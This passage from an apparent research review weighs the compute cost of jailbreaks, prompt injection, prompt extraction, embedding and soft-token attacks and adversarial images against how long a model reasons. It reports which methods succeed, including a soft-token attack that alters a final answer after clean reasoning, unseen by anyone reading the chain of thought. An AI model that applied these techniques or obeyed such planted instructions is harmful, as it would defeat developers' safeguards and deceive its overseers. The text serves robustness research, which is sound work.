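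The researchers didn't attack Qwen3 8B directly with gradients, so the saving on that target is unknown. They also didn't report how often the model complied with the unaltered requests, so some of the 15% may be requests it would have answered anyway.

### Attacks that need more than ten steps

"Not reached" in the table means not reached within ten steps, which is very short for a gradient attack. Beyer and colleagues ran the same attack for 250 steps. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) reports the opposite ranking from tests that allowed far more compute. Across ten models, an attack that combines a template with random search over added tokens succeeded on 89% of requests on average, GCG on 28%, and PAIR on 13%. On Llama 2 7B, the random search used a median of about 34,000 teraFLOPs, some 85 times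 what the gradient attack needed to reach 50% success on Qwen2.5 7B. The two studies also used different judges, and Boreiko and colleagues gave every model a prompt that stressed safety, so the compute budget may not explain the whole reversal. Still, a ranking measured over ten steps is weak evidence of how the attacks would compare if an attacker used a hundred times as much compute.

The compute measured for an attack also depends on how efficiently the attacker uses it. GCG usually generates one response, at the end of its search, and Beyer and colleagues calculate that this response takes less than 0.01% of the compute. They matched the success of the usual attacks with up to 100 times fewer FLOPs by stopping the search earlier and sampling many responses. *Claudini* (2026) allowed between 10^17 and 10^18 FLOPs per attack on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, and found that AI agents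 could write gradient attacks that succeed more often with the same compute. Published compute figures are best treated as upper bounds that will fall as attacks improve.

Errors by the judge can make an attack appear to need even less computation. In one of Ehghaghi and colleagues' examples, nine rewrites turn a request about downloading pirated files undetected into a question about sharing open-source software. The judge is given only the latest wording, so it marks the harmless answer as a success. Boreiko and colleagues checked six judges against 2,000 hand-labelled responses and found that they wrongly flagged between 3% and 10% of the harmless ones. At a 10% error rate, a model that never failed would appear to pass the 50% mark after seven attempts, if the errors are independent. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *A Coin Flip for Safety* that such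 judges fail to measure robustness reliably, and report problems when the attack changes.

### What a FLOP count leaves out

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts calls to the target and calls to the attacker's own model separately instead of adding up all of an attack's computation, for two reasons. Nobody outside the company that runs a closed model knows how many FLOPs it uses. Calls to the target also carry a risk that an attacker's private computation doesn't, because providers limit how fast customers can send requests and may suspend an account that keeps sending harmful ones, so two attacks with equal FLOPs can expose the attacker to very different levels of risk.

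Their results show why one total can mislead. ReNeLLM, an attack that rewrites and disguises requests, averaged only 3.9 calls to the target across five models, but it also made many calls to its own model. As in the tests by Feng and colleagues, rankings changed with the number of attempts. Against Llama 3.1 8B, a tree-search attack called TAP did better than best-of-N sampling at five target calls but worse at a hundred.

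Neither method counts human work. Eight hand-written templates from an attack called CodeAttack succeeded on 91% of requests on average in the same tests, without using an attacker model. They appear to take almost no computation because somebody had already invented them. That estimate is right for a person who copies the templates from the internet, but it leaves out the work of a person who has to find a new one after the developer blocks them. The methods also ignore how much an answer is worth to the attacker. Ehghaghi and colleagues count every success equally and acknowledge that later work should take this value into account.

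Attack and defence are hard to compare mainly because, when an attacker queries a hosted model, the provider's machines generate the response but the FLOPs are counted as the attacker's. Longer responses or a larger model therefore make the attack appear to require more compute from the attacker, even if the model is no harder to fool. This matters most when a defender lengthens the model's reasoning. The FLOPs per attempt are certain to rise, so the test of a real gain in robustness is whether each attempt is less likely to succeed.

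## Does longer reasoning make a model harder to attack?

Zaremba and colleagues started this line of research in January 2025 by testing longer reasoning as a defence on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. As the models reasoned for longer, many attacks began to fail almost every time, but attacks that reworded harmful requests kept working. Later tests on other models have mostly shown the same pattern, though a few suggest the opposite.

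### A sum, a rule and an attacker

Most of the experiments used a task that no real attacker would care about. The prompt told the model to ignore everything between two markers, then asked it to solve an addition, a multiplication or a harder mathematics problem. The attacker wrote the text between the markers and tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. The instruction to ignore the marked text is a security specification, which is a rule, stated in the prompt or learned in training, that tells the model what adversarial content to disregard or refuse. Zaremba and colleagues chose an artificial rule so that nobody could dispute whether the model broke it, since they only had to check whether the final number was the one the attacker wanted.

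In the many-shot attack, the attacker fills the text it controls with worked examples that all end in the answer it wants. Its budget is the length of that text in tokens. Longer attacks succeeded more often, but at any fixed length the success rate tended to zero as the model used more compute for reasoning.

Attack success didn't always fall steadily as the model reasoned longer. When the attacker wanted the model to output seven times the correct answer, the attack failed at the lowest amount of reasoning, worked better with a little more, and then worked less well as reasoning increased further. Zaremba and colleagues believe the model needs some minimum of computation to do what the attacker wants, since it has to solve the problem before it can multiply the answer by seven. Over that initial range, the attacker needs less compute when the defender uses more.

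In another attack, a small reasoning model made up to 25 attempts, with no prescribed strategy, and received a description of the target's response after each one. This attack also succeeded less often as the target used more reasoning compute, both on the mathematics and on an internal OpenAI test of clear-cut rules. This is better evidence than the many-shot result because the attacker adapts to its failures, although 25 attempts is few compared with the 10,000 that Hughes and colleagues allowed.

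The web test comes closest to how people use agents. The model received a factual question that is hard to answer from memory, along with a web page containing the answer. The attacker had planted instructions on the page telling the model to reply with the word "COMPROMISED". With enough reasoning, the attack's success rate fell to zero in most settings. In a longer browsing task, with the instructions in the last of several web results, the success rate approached zero once reasoning passed a certain amount. Raising the number of planted instructions from 1 to 256 made little difference in that task, perhaps because other messages came between the last page and the final answer. Better-written instructions might have succeeded more often, and the researchers suggest testing stronger ones.

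### Forty people against o1-preview

Zaremba and colleagues also asked forty human red-teamers, people who attack a system to test it, to try to make o1-preview break its content policies. The researchers set the model to one of five reasoning levels, in random order, without telling the red-teamers which level it was. The red-teamers kept going until they had 20 varied, successful prompts at each level. The researchers then tried each of these prompts at the other four levels.

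| Requested reasoning level | Success of 80 prompts found at other levels | Average attempts per successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (highest) | 19% | 22.6 |

An average of 11.0 attempts per success corresponds to a 9% chance of success per attempt, and an average of 22.6 to a 4% chance. Each average is based on only 20 successes. If attempts were independent, the standard errors would be about 2.3 attempts at the lowest level and 4.9 at the highest, so the difference between those two averages is about twice its standard error. The averages at levels 2, 3 and 4 are statistically indistinguishable.

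The transfer figures probably exaggerate the gain from longer reasoning. The lowest reasoning level was tested only on prompts that had beaten higher levels, and the highest only on prompts that had beaten lower ones. If beating a model that reasons for longer takes a stronger prompt, the lowest level had the harder test.

### Why this gives no exchange rate

The red-teamers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest. Converting that into an exchange rate also requires knowing how much more computation the highest level used, but the paper's text only numbers the levels and gives no token or FLOP counts. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, also complain that the paper gives little detail about how OpenAI lengthened the reasoning.

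The slope depends heavily on the missing number. It is about 1 if level 5 used twice as much computation as level 1, but below 0.2 if it used a hundred times as much.

The charts for the automated attacks don't fill the gap, because Zaremba and colleagues plot the defender's compute on a logarithmic axis but fit no slope. Where success falls to zero at every level of attacker compute plotted, the line of equal success lies above the top of the chart. That is good for the defender, but it sets only a lower limit on the compute an attacker would need.

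### Why harmful requests were different

Reasoning helped against jailbreaks fixed in advance. Zaremba and colleagues applied 35 known jailbreaks to 60 requests that violate OpenAI's policies, and scored each model on the worst 10% of its responses to each request. Scores improved almost steadily with reasoning compute. But when an attacking model could reword the requests freely, it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning.

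The researchers attribute this more to the scoring than to the model. Many of the requests concern dual-use information, which has both harmful and legitimate uses, and the attacking model usually tried early on to remove the harmful intent. In one case, a request for ways to hide dangerous plans from other people became a request for an educational comparison of privacy tools. Answering the new request breaks no rule, but the grader compared the answer with the original request and counted it as a success for the attacker. The judge used by Ehghaghi and colleagues had the opposite problem, since it was given only the latest wording. Both designs can count harmless answers as successful attacks.

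Putting the requests in the past tense caused a similar problem. The many-shot attack succeeded less than 5% of the time with the original wording but up to 25% of the time with the past tense, and extra reasoning didn't appear to reduce this. For example, when asked how people used to plagiarise without detection, the model gave a general account of copying and paraphrasing, which the grader marked as help with wrongdoing.

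This explanation is plausible, but it is based on reading a sample of the responses. The researchers don't report regrading the responses against the policies the model was supposed to follow, so it is unclear how many of the "successes" were harmless. An attacker who only wanted the dual-use information would still have got it, even if the policies allowed the model to provide it.

Zaremba and colleagues list four conditions that a model has to meet to respond safely under attack:

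1. It can separate its input into parts, so that it can tell data from instructions and more authoritative instructions from less authoritative ones.
2. A specification exists that says what to allow, what to disallow and how to resolve conflicts.
3. It knows the specification, either from the prompt or from training.
4. It can apply the specification to particular cases, including cases unlike those in its training.

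They conclude that reasoning helps with the fourth condition and that their work doesn't address the other three. In the arithmetic test, the prompt already meets those three, since markers separate the attacker's text from the problem and the rule is explicit and visible. The model only has to apply the rule to strange input. The researchers compare the specification to the law and the model to a judge. Like a judge, a model can become more reliable with time to think, but that time doesn't fix a badly written specification.

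Suppose a policy gives no clear answer for one request in five. Longer reasoning may reduce mistakes on the other four, but an attacker who rewords every request until it falls in the unclear fifth will keep succeeding. Images can defeat the fourth condition in another way, because a model that misreads its input is unlikely to apply a rule to it. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* notes that altered images still fooled a version of o1 39% of the time at the highest compute plotted.

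### Twelve open models and a word that delays the answer

Wu and colleagues repeated the test on twelve open-weight reasoning models, most of them with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They controlled the defender's inference compute with budget forcing, which sets the length of the reasoning chain. When the chain reaches the chosen number of tokens, the program inserts the marker that ends reasoning, followed by "Final Answer:", and the model has to reply. If the model starts to end its reasoning earlier, the program adds "Wait," instead of the marker, and the model continues. The chosen lengths ranged from 100 to 16,000 tokens.

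Unlike OpenAI's numbered levels, budget forcing makes the defender's inference compute visible, but it can't guarantee that the extra tokens are useful. According to *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026), longer answers to ordinary problems are on average less accurate than shorter ones, and a model that has already found the right answer sometimes switches to a wrong one as it keeps reasoning.

The attacks covered three situations, and the attacker saw only the final answer in each. For prompt injection, the researchers hid an unrelated instruction in a document, such as a question about what books are made of at the end of a passage on financial law. For prompt extraction, a user tried to get the model to reveal a secret passcode from its instructions. For harmful requests, the researchers simply asked 450 unsafe questions. Robustness here means the share of attacks that fail.

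QwQ-32B's robustness to injection rose from about 35% at 100 tokens to about 75% at 16,000, and its robustness to extraction rose from around 60% to 80%. Most of the other models also improved on both. Robustness to harmful requests barely changed, with Qwen3-8B staying around 70% throughout.

Because the number of reasoning tokens is known, these figures allow a rough estimate of how many more attempts an attacker needs as the reasoning budget grows. For QwQ-32B on injection, the attack's success rate fell from 65% to 25% as the budget grew 160-fold. If every case had the same chance of success and the attacker could retry, it would need about 3.6 times as many attempts to get back to 65%, which is a log-log slope of about 0.26. For extraction, the same calculation gives 2.3 times as many attempts and a slope of 0.16. The chance of success does vary between cases, so neither slope is precise,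 but both are far below 1.

The true gain could be smaller or larger. Cutting a model off after 100 tokens is unnatural if it was trained to reason for thousands, so part of the improvement may just be recovery from the interruption. But the last several thousand tokens may add little, in which case a defender could stop earlier and get nearly the same gain with less compute. The attacks were also mild. Nobody optimised the stray question about books to fool the model, and Wu and colleagues didn't vary the attacker's effort.

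The flat result for harmful requests has two possible explanations. Wu and colleagues suggest, as Zaremba's team did, that such requests are ambiguous. But their injection and extraction prompts also included an explicit rule, such as not to follow instructions in the data, and the harmful requests did not. Repeating the experiment with an explicit policy added to the harmful requests would show whether the ambiguity or the missing rule matters.

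### When the model settles on an answer

Another explanation is that whether a model refuses a harmful request is settled before it starts to reason. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested this on four open-weight models with about 2,500 harmful requests and 2,900 harmless ones. They trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity at the first token of the reasoning chain. The classifier predicted with up to 88% accuracy whether the model would eventually refuse or comply, after adjusting for how often each outcome occurred. The first word itself was close to useless as a predictor, so the signal was in the model's internal activity and not in the text.

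An early signal doesn't prove that the reasoning has no effect, since some requests are so obvious that no amount of reasoning could change the answer. The researchers therefore cut reasoning chains off at various points and generated eight final answers from each cut. After 20% of the chain, the eight answers nearly always agreed on whether to refuse. The researchers also compared each model with its reasoning switched on and off, and between 70% and 97% of prompts got the same verdict either way.

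Where the verdict did change, no model improved on both harmful and harmless requests. With reasoning on, three of the models complied more often with both, while the fourth, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, refused more of both. Forcing the models to reason past their natural stopping point didn't change this pattern. A lower attack success rate can therefore come from a general reluctance to answer, and testing only harmful requests can't reveal this.

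Prompt injection may work differently. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) reports that an agent decides whether to follow a planted instruction while it reasons, not when it reads the instruction. If both findings hold generally, they would explain why extra reasoning helps against injections but does so little against plain harmful requests, where the decision is mostly made before the reasoning starts. However, the two studies used different methods, and no one has yet run both on the same models.

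There is also evidence that reasoning can make harmful requests more dangerous. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) limited the number of reasoning tokens for three sizes of DeepSeek-R1 model. On requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, attack success fell almost steadily as the limit dropped from 1,024 tokens to under ten, and was lowest with reasoning off. On a set of harder jailbreaks, success stayed high between 1,024 and 32 tokens and dropped sharply only near zero. Wu and colleagues never went below 100 tokens, so they would have missed that sharp drop.

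The share of a model's reasoning that deals with safety may be a better measure than the reasoning's length. *RAPO* (2026) found that this share was larger in chains that ended in refusal than in chains that ended in a successful jailbreak, and that it shrank as the attacks became more complex. A model can write thousands of tokens about how to complete a task while barely considering whether it should. The link between safety reasoning and refusal is a correlation, however, and a model that is already going to refuse has more reason to write about safety.

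### Effort settings on newer models

Commercial models usually let a customer request low, medium or high reasoning effort, and the model then chooses how many tokens to write. *Safety Paradox* (Hoang, Le and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few studies that recorded both the effort setting and the number of tokens written. Its attack is a single message that exploits a model's skill at recognising harmful text. The researchers sent it with 520 harmful requests.

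| Model | Requested effort | Reasoning tokens used | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-chat | none | none | 99.0% |
| GPT-5 | low | 595 | 33.7% |
| GPT-5 | medium | 1,732 | about 51.5% |
| GPT-5 | high | 3,825 | about 51.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | none | none | 98.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | low | 55 | 91.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | medium | 484 | 6.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | high | 3,843 | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | all settings | about 120 | 93.7–96.2% |
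| Gemma 4 26B | off | none | 98.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | on | over 1,600 | 76.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | off | none | 43.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | on | over 2,400 | 95.2% |

The 595 tokens of reasoning may not fully explain the drop from 99.0% to 33.7%. GPT-5 always reasons, so Hoang and colleagues used a separate model, GPT-5-chat, as the version without reasoning, and the two models may also differ in their training. Within GPT-5 itself, more reasoning effort made the attack more successful.

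Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about 120 tokens at every effort setting, so although it appeared to gain nothing from reasoning, we can't tell what effect 4,000 tokens would have had. A defender who asks for high effort may therefore not get it. Zaremba and colleagues had already warned that their control over how much compute a model uses was imperfect.

The result for GPT-OSS-20B favors the defender more than any other in these tests. From medium to high effort, the model's reasoning grew about eightfold and the attack's success rate fell from 6.9% to 0.2%. If every request had the same chance of success, an attacker would need about 10 attempts at medium effort and about 350 at high effort for an even chance of succeeding at least once. That is a slope of about 1.7, well above parity. But the 0.2% comes from a single success in 520 requests, and with five successes the slope would have been about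 1.

Hoang and colleagues credit OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which trains a model to recall safety rules and reason about them before it answers. In terms of the four conditions, the training supplies knowledge of the rules, which the model can then apply when it reasons for longer. This explanation fits GPT-OSS well but is less convincing for GPT-5, which they say had the same kind of training and did worse with more reasoning.

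The gain from longer reasoning also depends on the attack. *Strong but Brittle* (2025) found that two other attacks on GPT-OSS models succeeded more than 85% of the time at low, medium and high effort. Small changes to one attack can matter more than the effort setting. When Hoang and colleagues removed parts of their prompt, its success rate against GPT-5 at low effort ranged from 31.7% to 66.0%, a larger difference than the one between low and high effort.

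Tests of hosted models have a further problem, because the provider may filter requests before the model sees them. *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) reports attack success rates against GPT-5 of 14.0% at minimal effort, 23.0% at low effort and 0% at medium. At medium effort, however, most requests returned an error message and no output from the model, and the researchers suspect a separate safety system was responsible. If they are right, the 0% reflects that system, and only the rise from 14.0% to 23.0% can be attributed to reasoning.

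For agents, the results are mixed. *Risky-Bench* (2026) compared four models with reasoning on and off, across three kinds of everyday service and five routes of attack, and found that the effect varied with the model and the service. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved by 2 percentage points in one service, and DeepSeek-V3.2 improved by 2 points in one and 6 in another. Reasoning helped most consistently against forged entries in an agent's memory. Attack success there fell by 8 points in all three services, possibly because reasoning helps a model spot inconsistencies in a false history.

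Evaluators nonetheless tend to assume that more reasoning effort means more protection. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which compares how well leading models resist jailbreaks, runs most of them at high effort on the grounds that this is close to their most robust setting. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, it first screened jailbreaks at medium effort, then retested the promising ones at high effort. The GPT-5 results above show that the assumption can be wrong for a particular attack. Customers who choose a lower setting to save money may also get less protection than the published score suggests.

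Longer reasoning appears to make a model only slightly harder to attack when the attacker is well trained. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, trained a model to write prompt injections against GPT-5.6-Terra and tested it on 560 cases with the target set to low, medium and high effort. With one attempt per case, the attacker succeeded 19.4% of the time at low effort, 18.3% at medium and 17.6% at high. With ten attempts, it succeeded 48.4%, 45.0% and 43.6% of the time. If success keeps rising with further attempts as it did over the first ten, an attacker needs roughly 14 attempts at high effort to match the success rate of 10 at low effort.

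Overall attack success also fell as reasoning effort rose on a second benchmark, although some groups of tasks broke the pattern. Without token counts for the three settings, we can't calculate a slope, but the defender would break even only if high effort used less than 1.5 times as many tokens as low effort. Yin and colleagues also didn't retrain their attacker for each setting, so one trained against high effort might need fewer than 14.

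## Do the gains hold when the attacker has the model's weights?

The attackers who struggled against longer reasoning mostly worked by trial and error, trying an input, seeing how the model answered, and then trying another. An attacker with the weights can instead use gradients to choose inputs.

The gradient is an imperfect guide for attacks that use text. A model converts each token into an embedding, a list of often thousands of numbers, and the gradient may point in a direction where no real token lies. The gradient attack GCG therefore has to try 128 candidate replacements at every step. An attacker who can set the embedding's numbers directly, or change the pixels of an image, can follow the gradient without testing candidates. By Ehghaghi and colleagues' count, this reduces each search step from 131 forward passes to about three.

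In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) attacked chat models that don't write out reasoning. They left the weights unchanged and added a few embeddings after each harmful request, which they tuned with no limit on size. The models answered at least 99.4% of requests without a refusal phrase at least once during the search. Embeddings tuned on half of the requests also worked on nearly all of the other half. The attack took less computation than retraining the model to remove its safety training, and it succeeded at least as often. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* (2026) reports an embedding attack that used up to ten times less computation than earlier attacks and typically got its first success on a new prompt within a minute on all six models tested.

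### Soft tokens against o1

Zaremba and colleagues adapted the idea to reasoning models, using the mathematics tasks in which the prompt tells the model to ignore everything between two markers. The attacker fills that space with soft tokens, which are freely tuned embeddings. The researchers tuned and tested them in four steps:

1. They split the problems into a training set and a test set.
2. They had the model answer the training problems at various amounts of reasoning, and kept its reasoning chains.
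3. They tuned the soft tokens to maximise the probability that the model would write the kept chain and then give the attacker's answer.
4. They put the finished soft tokens into the test problems, let the model reason afresh, and counted how often it gave the attacker's answer.

The third step rewards soft tokens that leave the reasoning intact and change only the answer, and the optimized tokens could do this. In one published example, the model solved an algebra problem correctly, noted that it should ignore the marked text, wrote that the answer was 259, and then gave 42 as its final answer. More reasoning can't correct an error introduced after the reasoning ends, and anyone monitoring the chain of thought would have seen nothing wrong before the last line.

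Even so, more reasoning lowered the attack's success in nearly all of the tasks. The model did worst when the problem was hard and the attacker's goal was easy. These attacks used a single soft token and varied the number of optimisation steps. When the researchers varied the number of unrestricted soft tokens instead, the attack's success rate quickly rose to nearly 100%.

The attacker tunes the soft tokens on fixed reasoning chains, but the attacked model writes new ones, and a longer chain can differ more from those the attacker trained on. Some of the benefit of longer reasoning may therefore come from a weakness in this particular attack. But each optimisation step processes the whole chain, so a step takes nearly ten times as much compute when the reasoning is ten times as long. Charts that measure the attacker's effort in steps leave out this extra compute.

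### Why the soft tokens grew a thousandfold

During tuning, the soft tokens' norm (their length as vectors) grew to more than 1,000 times that of ordinary embeddings. Zaremba and colleagues don't say why, but the usual design of language models may explain it.

A model keeps a running vector for each position in the text. The vector starts as the token's embedding, and each layer takes it as input and adds its output to it. In a common design, according to *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026), each layer rescales its own copy of the vector before using it, but nothing rescales the running vector itself. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) points out that a layer can overwrite the running vector only if its output is of similar size.

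A huge soft token would therefore be very hard for the model's layers to overwrite. Suppose it is 1,000 times as long as an ordinary embedding, and 50 layers each add a vector as long as an ordinary embedding. Together they can add at most 5% of the token's length, so its direction barely changes and every layer receives almost exactly what the attacker wrote. This explanation is only an inference, because real layers often add larger vectors and OpenAI hasn't published o1's design.

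*Steerable by Design* (2026) reports a soft-token attack meant to suppress a concept in a model's output. The model rescales its input embeddings, so only their direction matters. After 64 steps of the attack, 81% of the concept remained, and 256 steps did no better. The model also attaches other vectors to each token, and when the attacker could tune those as well, only 28% of the concept remained. The attack did little when the researchers confined these vectors to mixtures of real tokens' vectors.

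Zaremba and colleagues also tested a norm limit, shrinking the soft tokens back to the average norm of a real embedding every few steps. More reasoning helped against these tokens too, but attacks that used enough of them remained quite effective at every amount of reasoning tested.

The researchers found that one capped soft token was still relatively far from the embedding of any real token. This is consistent with *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature* (Bailey and colleagues, 2023), which found that soft prompts occupy different regions from natural language. Soft prompts can work well in those regions. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026) describes one that reproduced 97% of the effect of an instruction to be concise. At one middle layer, a tool trained to reconstruct the model's activity on normal text had about 50 times as much error on this prompt as on random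 tokens.

The capped tokens also disturbed the model's reasoning. In one example, the model read the marked text several times, reported a different string each time, and finally got the multiplication right. This attack sometimes lengthened the model's reasoning, so the attacker caused some of the extra computation.

The best possible soft tokens would give an upper bound on the attacker's success with text of the same length, because any text is also a sequence of embeddings. But a search may not find them. The researchers say that the norm limit made the search harder, and they are less confident that the attack with this limit is as strong as it could be.

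### Who could use such an attack?

Ordinary customers can't insert soft tokens because the interface converts their text into embeddings itself, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can.

An attacker who has downloaded a model controls how long it reasons. To get a harmful answer, they can shorten the reasoning, turn it off where the model allows, or retrain the model. Reasoning protects a model only while the defender controls it, so any lasting protection against this attacker has to come from the weights themselves.

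When a company runs an open-weight model as an agent, an attacker can download the same model and use its gradients to search for a prompt injection. The company still controls the reasoning, and the attacker has to deliver the injection as ordinary text or images, so the attacker can't use soft tokens. Soft tokens also seem to transfer poorly to other models. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) tuned 80 of them on one model and inserted them into others with embeddings of the same size. It concludes that attacks on a model's internal representations fail to transfer where attacks on its ordinary inputs succeed.

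Images are the main exception, because an attacker can use gradients to adjust pixels almost as freely as embeddings, and many services let anyone upload a picture.

### Altered images and o1

Attack-Bard is a set of 200 images that researchers altered to fool a group of open models, hoping the images would also fool Google's chatbot Bard. They changed each pixel's colour values by at most 16 out of 255 steps (ε = 16/255). Zaremba and colleagues showed the images to a version of o1 with vision and asked it to name what was in them. At maximum reasoning, the attack's success rate fell only from about 46% to the 39% mentioned earlier.

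If every image had the same chance of success, an attacker who could keep sending new images would need about 1.25 times as many to make up for that drop. Even this may overstate the protection, because any wrong label counted as a success for the attacker, and more reasoning also made the model more accurate on unaltered images. Part of the drop may therefore just be better image recognition. The attack was also fairly weak, since nobody had optimised the images against o1.

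In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues give an example of how later reasoning can fail when an image is misread. They had three vision models describe an altered picture of an American coot, a black water bird, and gave each description to Claude 3.7 Sonnet to classify. The least robust model described an abstract picture of a person swimming, and Claude answered "seashore" with both a low and a high reasoning budget. The most robust model described a black bird, possibly a duck, and Claude named the wrong bird with the low budget but correctly named the coot with the high one.

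### The hypothesis that the rich get richer

McDonald and colleagues' explanation, the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH), is that defences based on inference compute gain more when the training data better reflect the components of the attacked input. If a model's training covered both instructions and altered images, it may be able to combine the two and follow an instruction despite an altered image, even if it never saw that particular pair. The hypothesis therefore predicts larger gains for models that are already robust.

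They tested it mainly on three versions of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images:

- **Low robustness:** LLaVA-v1.5 had no training on attacked images.
- **Medium robustness:** FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 has a vision encoder, the part that turns pixels into numbers the language model can read, that its developers fine-tuned on attacked images with a limit of 2/255.
- **High robustness:** Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 saw attacks with a limit of 8/255 throughout large-scale training of its vision encoder, and again while learning to follow instructions about images.

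On four standard tests with attacked images, their average scores were 1.0, 20.1 and 61.5.

The researchers attacked these models with projected gradient descent, or PGD. Each step nudges every pixel in the direction that makes the attacker's chosen output more likely, and then trims any change that exceeds the limit. They tracked the attacker's loss:

loss = −ln(probability of the attacker's chosen output)

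A higher loss is better for the defender.

### Does a rule help?

The first experiment tested a prompt injection inside a picture. A photograph of baseball players contained an insulting sentence, and the attacker altered the pixels by at most 16/255 to make the model repeat it. In half of the runs, the prompt included a security specification that limited the model to describing the non-text parts of the image. The researchers also wrote the start of the model's reply, a correct description of the players, so the model could obey the rule by stopping there.

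| Model's robustness | Rule in prompt | Attacker's loss near step 100 | Attacker's loss near step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | No | 6.4 | 2.0 |
| Low | Yes | 2.9 | attack succeeded |
| Medium | No | 7.5 | 7.0 |
| Medium | Yes | 9.3 | 7.2 |
| High | No | 13.5 | 12.4 |
| High | Yes | 21.2 | 21.1 |

The rule clearly helped only the most robust model, raising its loss from 12.4 to 21.1, which makes the insult about 6,000 times less likely. But the loss is an indirect measure of security. The attack success rate on this model was still zero at step 300 with or without the rule. A higher loss suggests the attacker would need more steps or a larger limit, but doesn't show how many more or how much larger. Each figure is also the average of only two runs on one picture.

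A bigger problem is that the large gain depended on the prepared reply, a correct answer that somebody had to supply in advance and that a deployed system wouldn't have. When McDonald and colleagues left the reply out, the rule had little effect on any of the models. When they replaced it with random tokens, the rule raised the most robust model's loss at step 300 only from 11.3 to 12.3. They argue that these results support their hypothesis, because the correct description lets the model follow its instructions by stopping.

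### Repeating the right answer

The second experiment varied the defender's computation. In one test, the researchers showed a model a picture of a football and asked for the ball's shape in one word, while the attacker tried to make it answer "Cube". The prompt told the model to trust the accompanying text over the picture if the two conflicted. The text was a sentence saying the ball was round, repeated zero to five times. The table gives the average number of steps before the attack succeeded, across questions about shape, colour and texture for four pictures.

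| Model's robustness | Pixel limit | No sentence | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 16/255 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 7.0 |
| Low | 64/255 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Medium | 16/255 | 18.8 | 24.7 | 26.5 | 27.2 |
| Medium | 64/255 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.3 | 9.2 |
| High | 64/255 | 25.4 | 50.8 | 57.5 | 63.2 |

At 16/255, the attack never broke the most robust model within the 100 steps allowed.

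McDonald and colleagues compare the number of steps gained, but an exchange rate depends on the factor by which the attacker's effort rises. At the larger limit, five sentences multiplied the attacker's steps by 1.2 for the least robust model, 1.4 for the middle one and 2.5 for the most robust. That order matches the hypothesis. In a second version of the test, which called the ball an "object", the factors were 1.6, 1.1 and 4.4. The most robust model still gained far more than the others, but the other two swapped places.

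The evidence from the smaller limit is also weaker when gains are measured as factors. The hypothesis predicts a larger benefit when attacked images resemble the training data more closely, as they should at the smaller limit. For the middle model, five sentences added 8.4 steps at 16/255 and only 2.5 at 64/255, but the corresponding factors are nearly the same, at about 1.45 and 1.37. The second version fits the prediction better, with the factor rising from 1.1 at the larger limit to 1.8 at the smaller one.

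Repeating a sentence is a crude way to add computation, and here the sentence contains the right answer. Including it once doubled the number of steps the attacker needed against the most robust model. That added only a few tokens to a prompt that already included an entire image, so a plot of attacker steps against defender computation would look extremely steep. Most of the benefit presumably comes from the information in the sentence. Going from one sentence to five raised the number of steps by only about a quarter, which is within the margin of error.

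The researchers checked whether extra tokens help regardless of content, by repeating random tokens on a single picture. The most robust model's average rose from 15.5 steps to between 18 and 37.5, with no steady trend. Length alone may therefore have some effect, though much less than a useful sentence does.

The pictures also make it unclear what should count as a successful attack. A limit of 64/255 lets each colour value change by up to a quarter of its full range. When the attack beat the most robust model, it had visibly turned the ball into a box, and the box had to be more convincing when the prompt included the sentence. "Cube" was then a reasonable description of the picture, although it was still wrong under the rule to trust the text.

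### Hardening the eyes of a reasoning model

The researchers then went back to Attack-Bard and let the models describe each image before choosing from 30 labels, which is closer to real reasoning than a repeated sentence. On altered images, accuracy rose from 38.0% to 44.5% for the least robust model, from 56.0% to 65.5% for the middle one, and from 62.0% to 73.0% for the most robust. The researchers count only the last two gains as statistically significant. But with 200 images, gains of 6.5 and 9.5 points are too close to tell apart, so this test doesn't show that the middle model benefited more than the least robust one.

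Results from two much larger models without such training are better evidence. Reasoning raised Llama-3.2-Vision-90B's score by 5 points on clean images and 0.5 on altered ones, and Qwen-2.5-VL-72B's by 10.5 points on clean images and 5 on altered ones. Both models had to choose from 1,000 labels, so their scores aren't comparable with those of the smaller models. Being larger evidently wasn't enough for either model to reason as well about altered images as about clean ones.

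The most practical test used InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, a reasoning model that accepts images. McDonald and colleagues controlled the length of its reasoning with budget forcing, as Wu and colleagues did for text. At first, thousands of reasoning tokens per image did little to improve its accuracy on Attack-Bard. They then hardened the model by fine-tuning only its vision encoder on attacked images, using one machine with four graphics processors, after which longer reasoning produced a significant gain. On a picture of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout, the hardened model's reasoning mentioned the snout 28 times in 2,048 tokens. The original model's reasoning mentioned it four times and concluded that it was absent, and the model gave the wrong answer.

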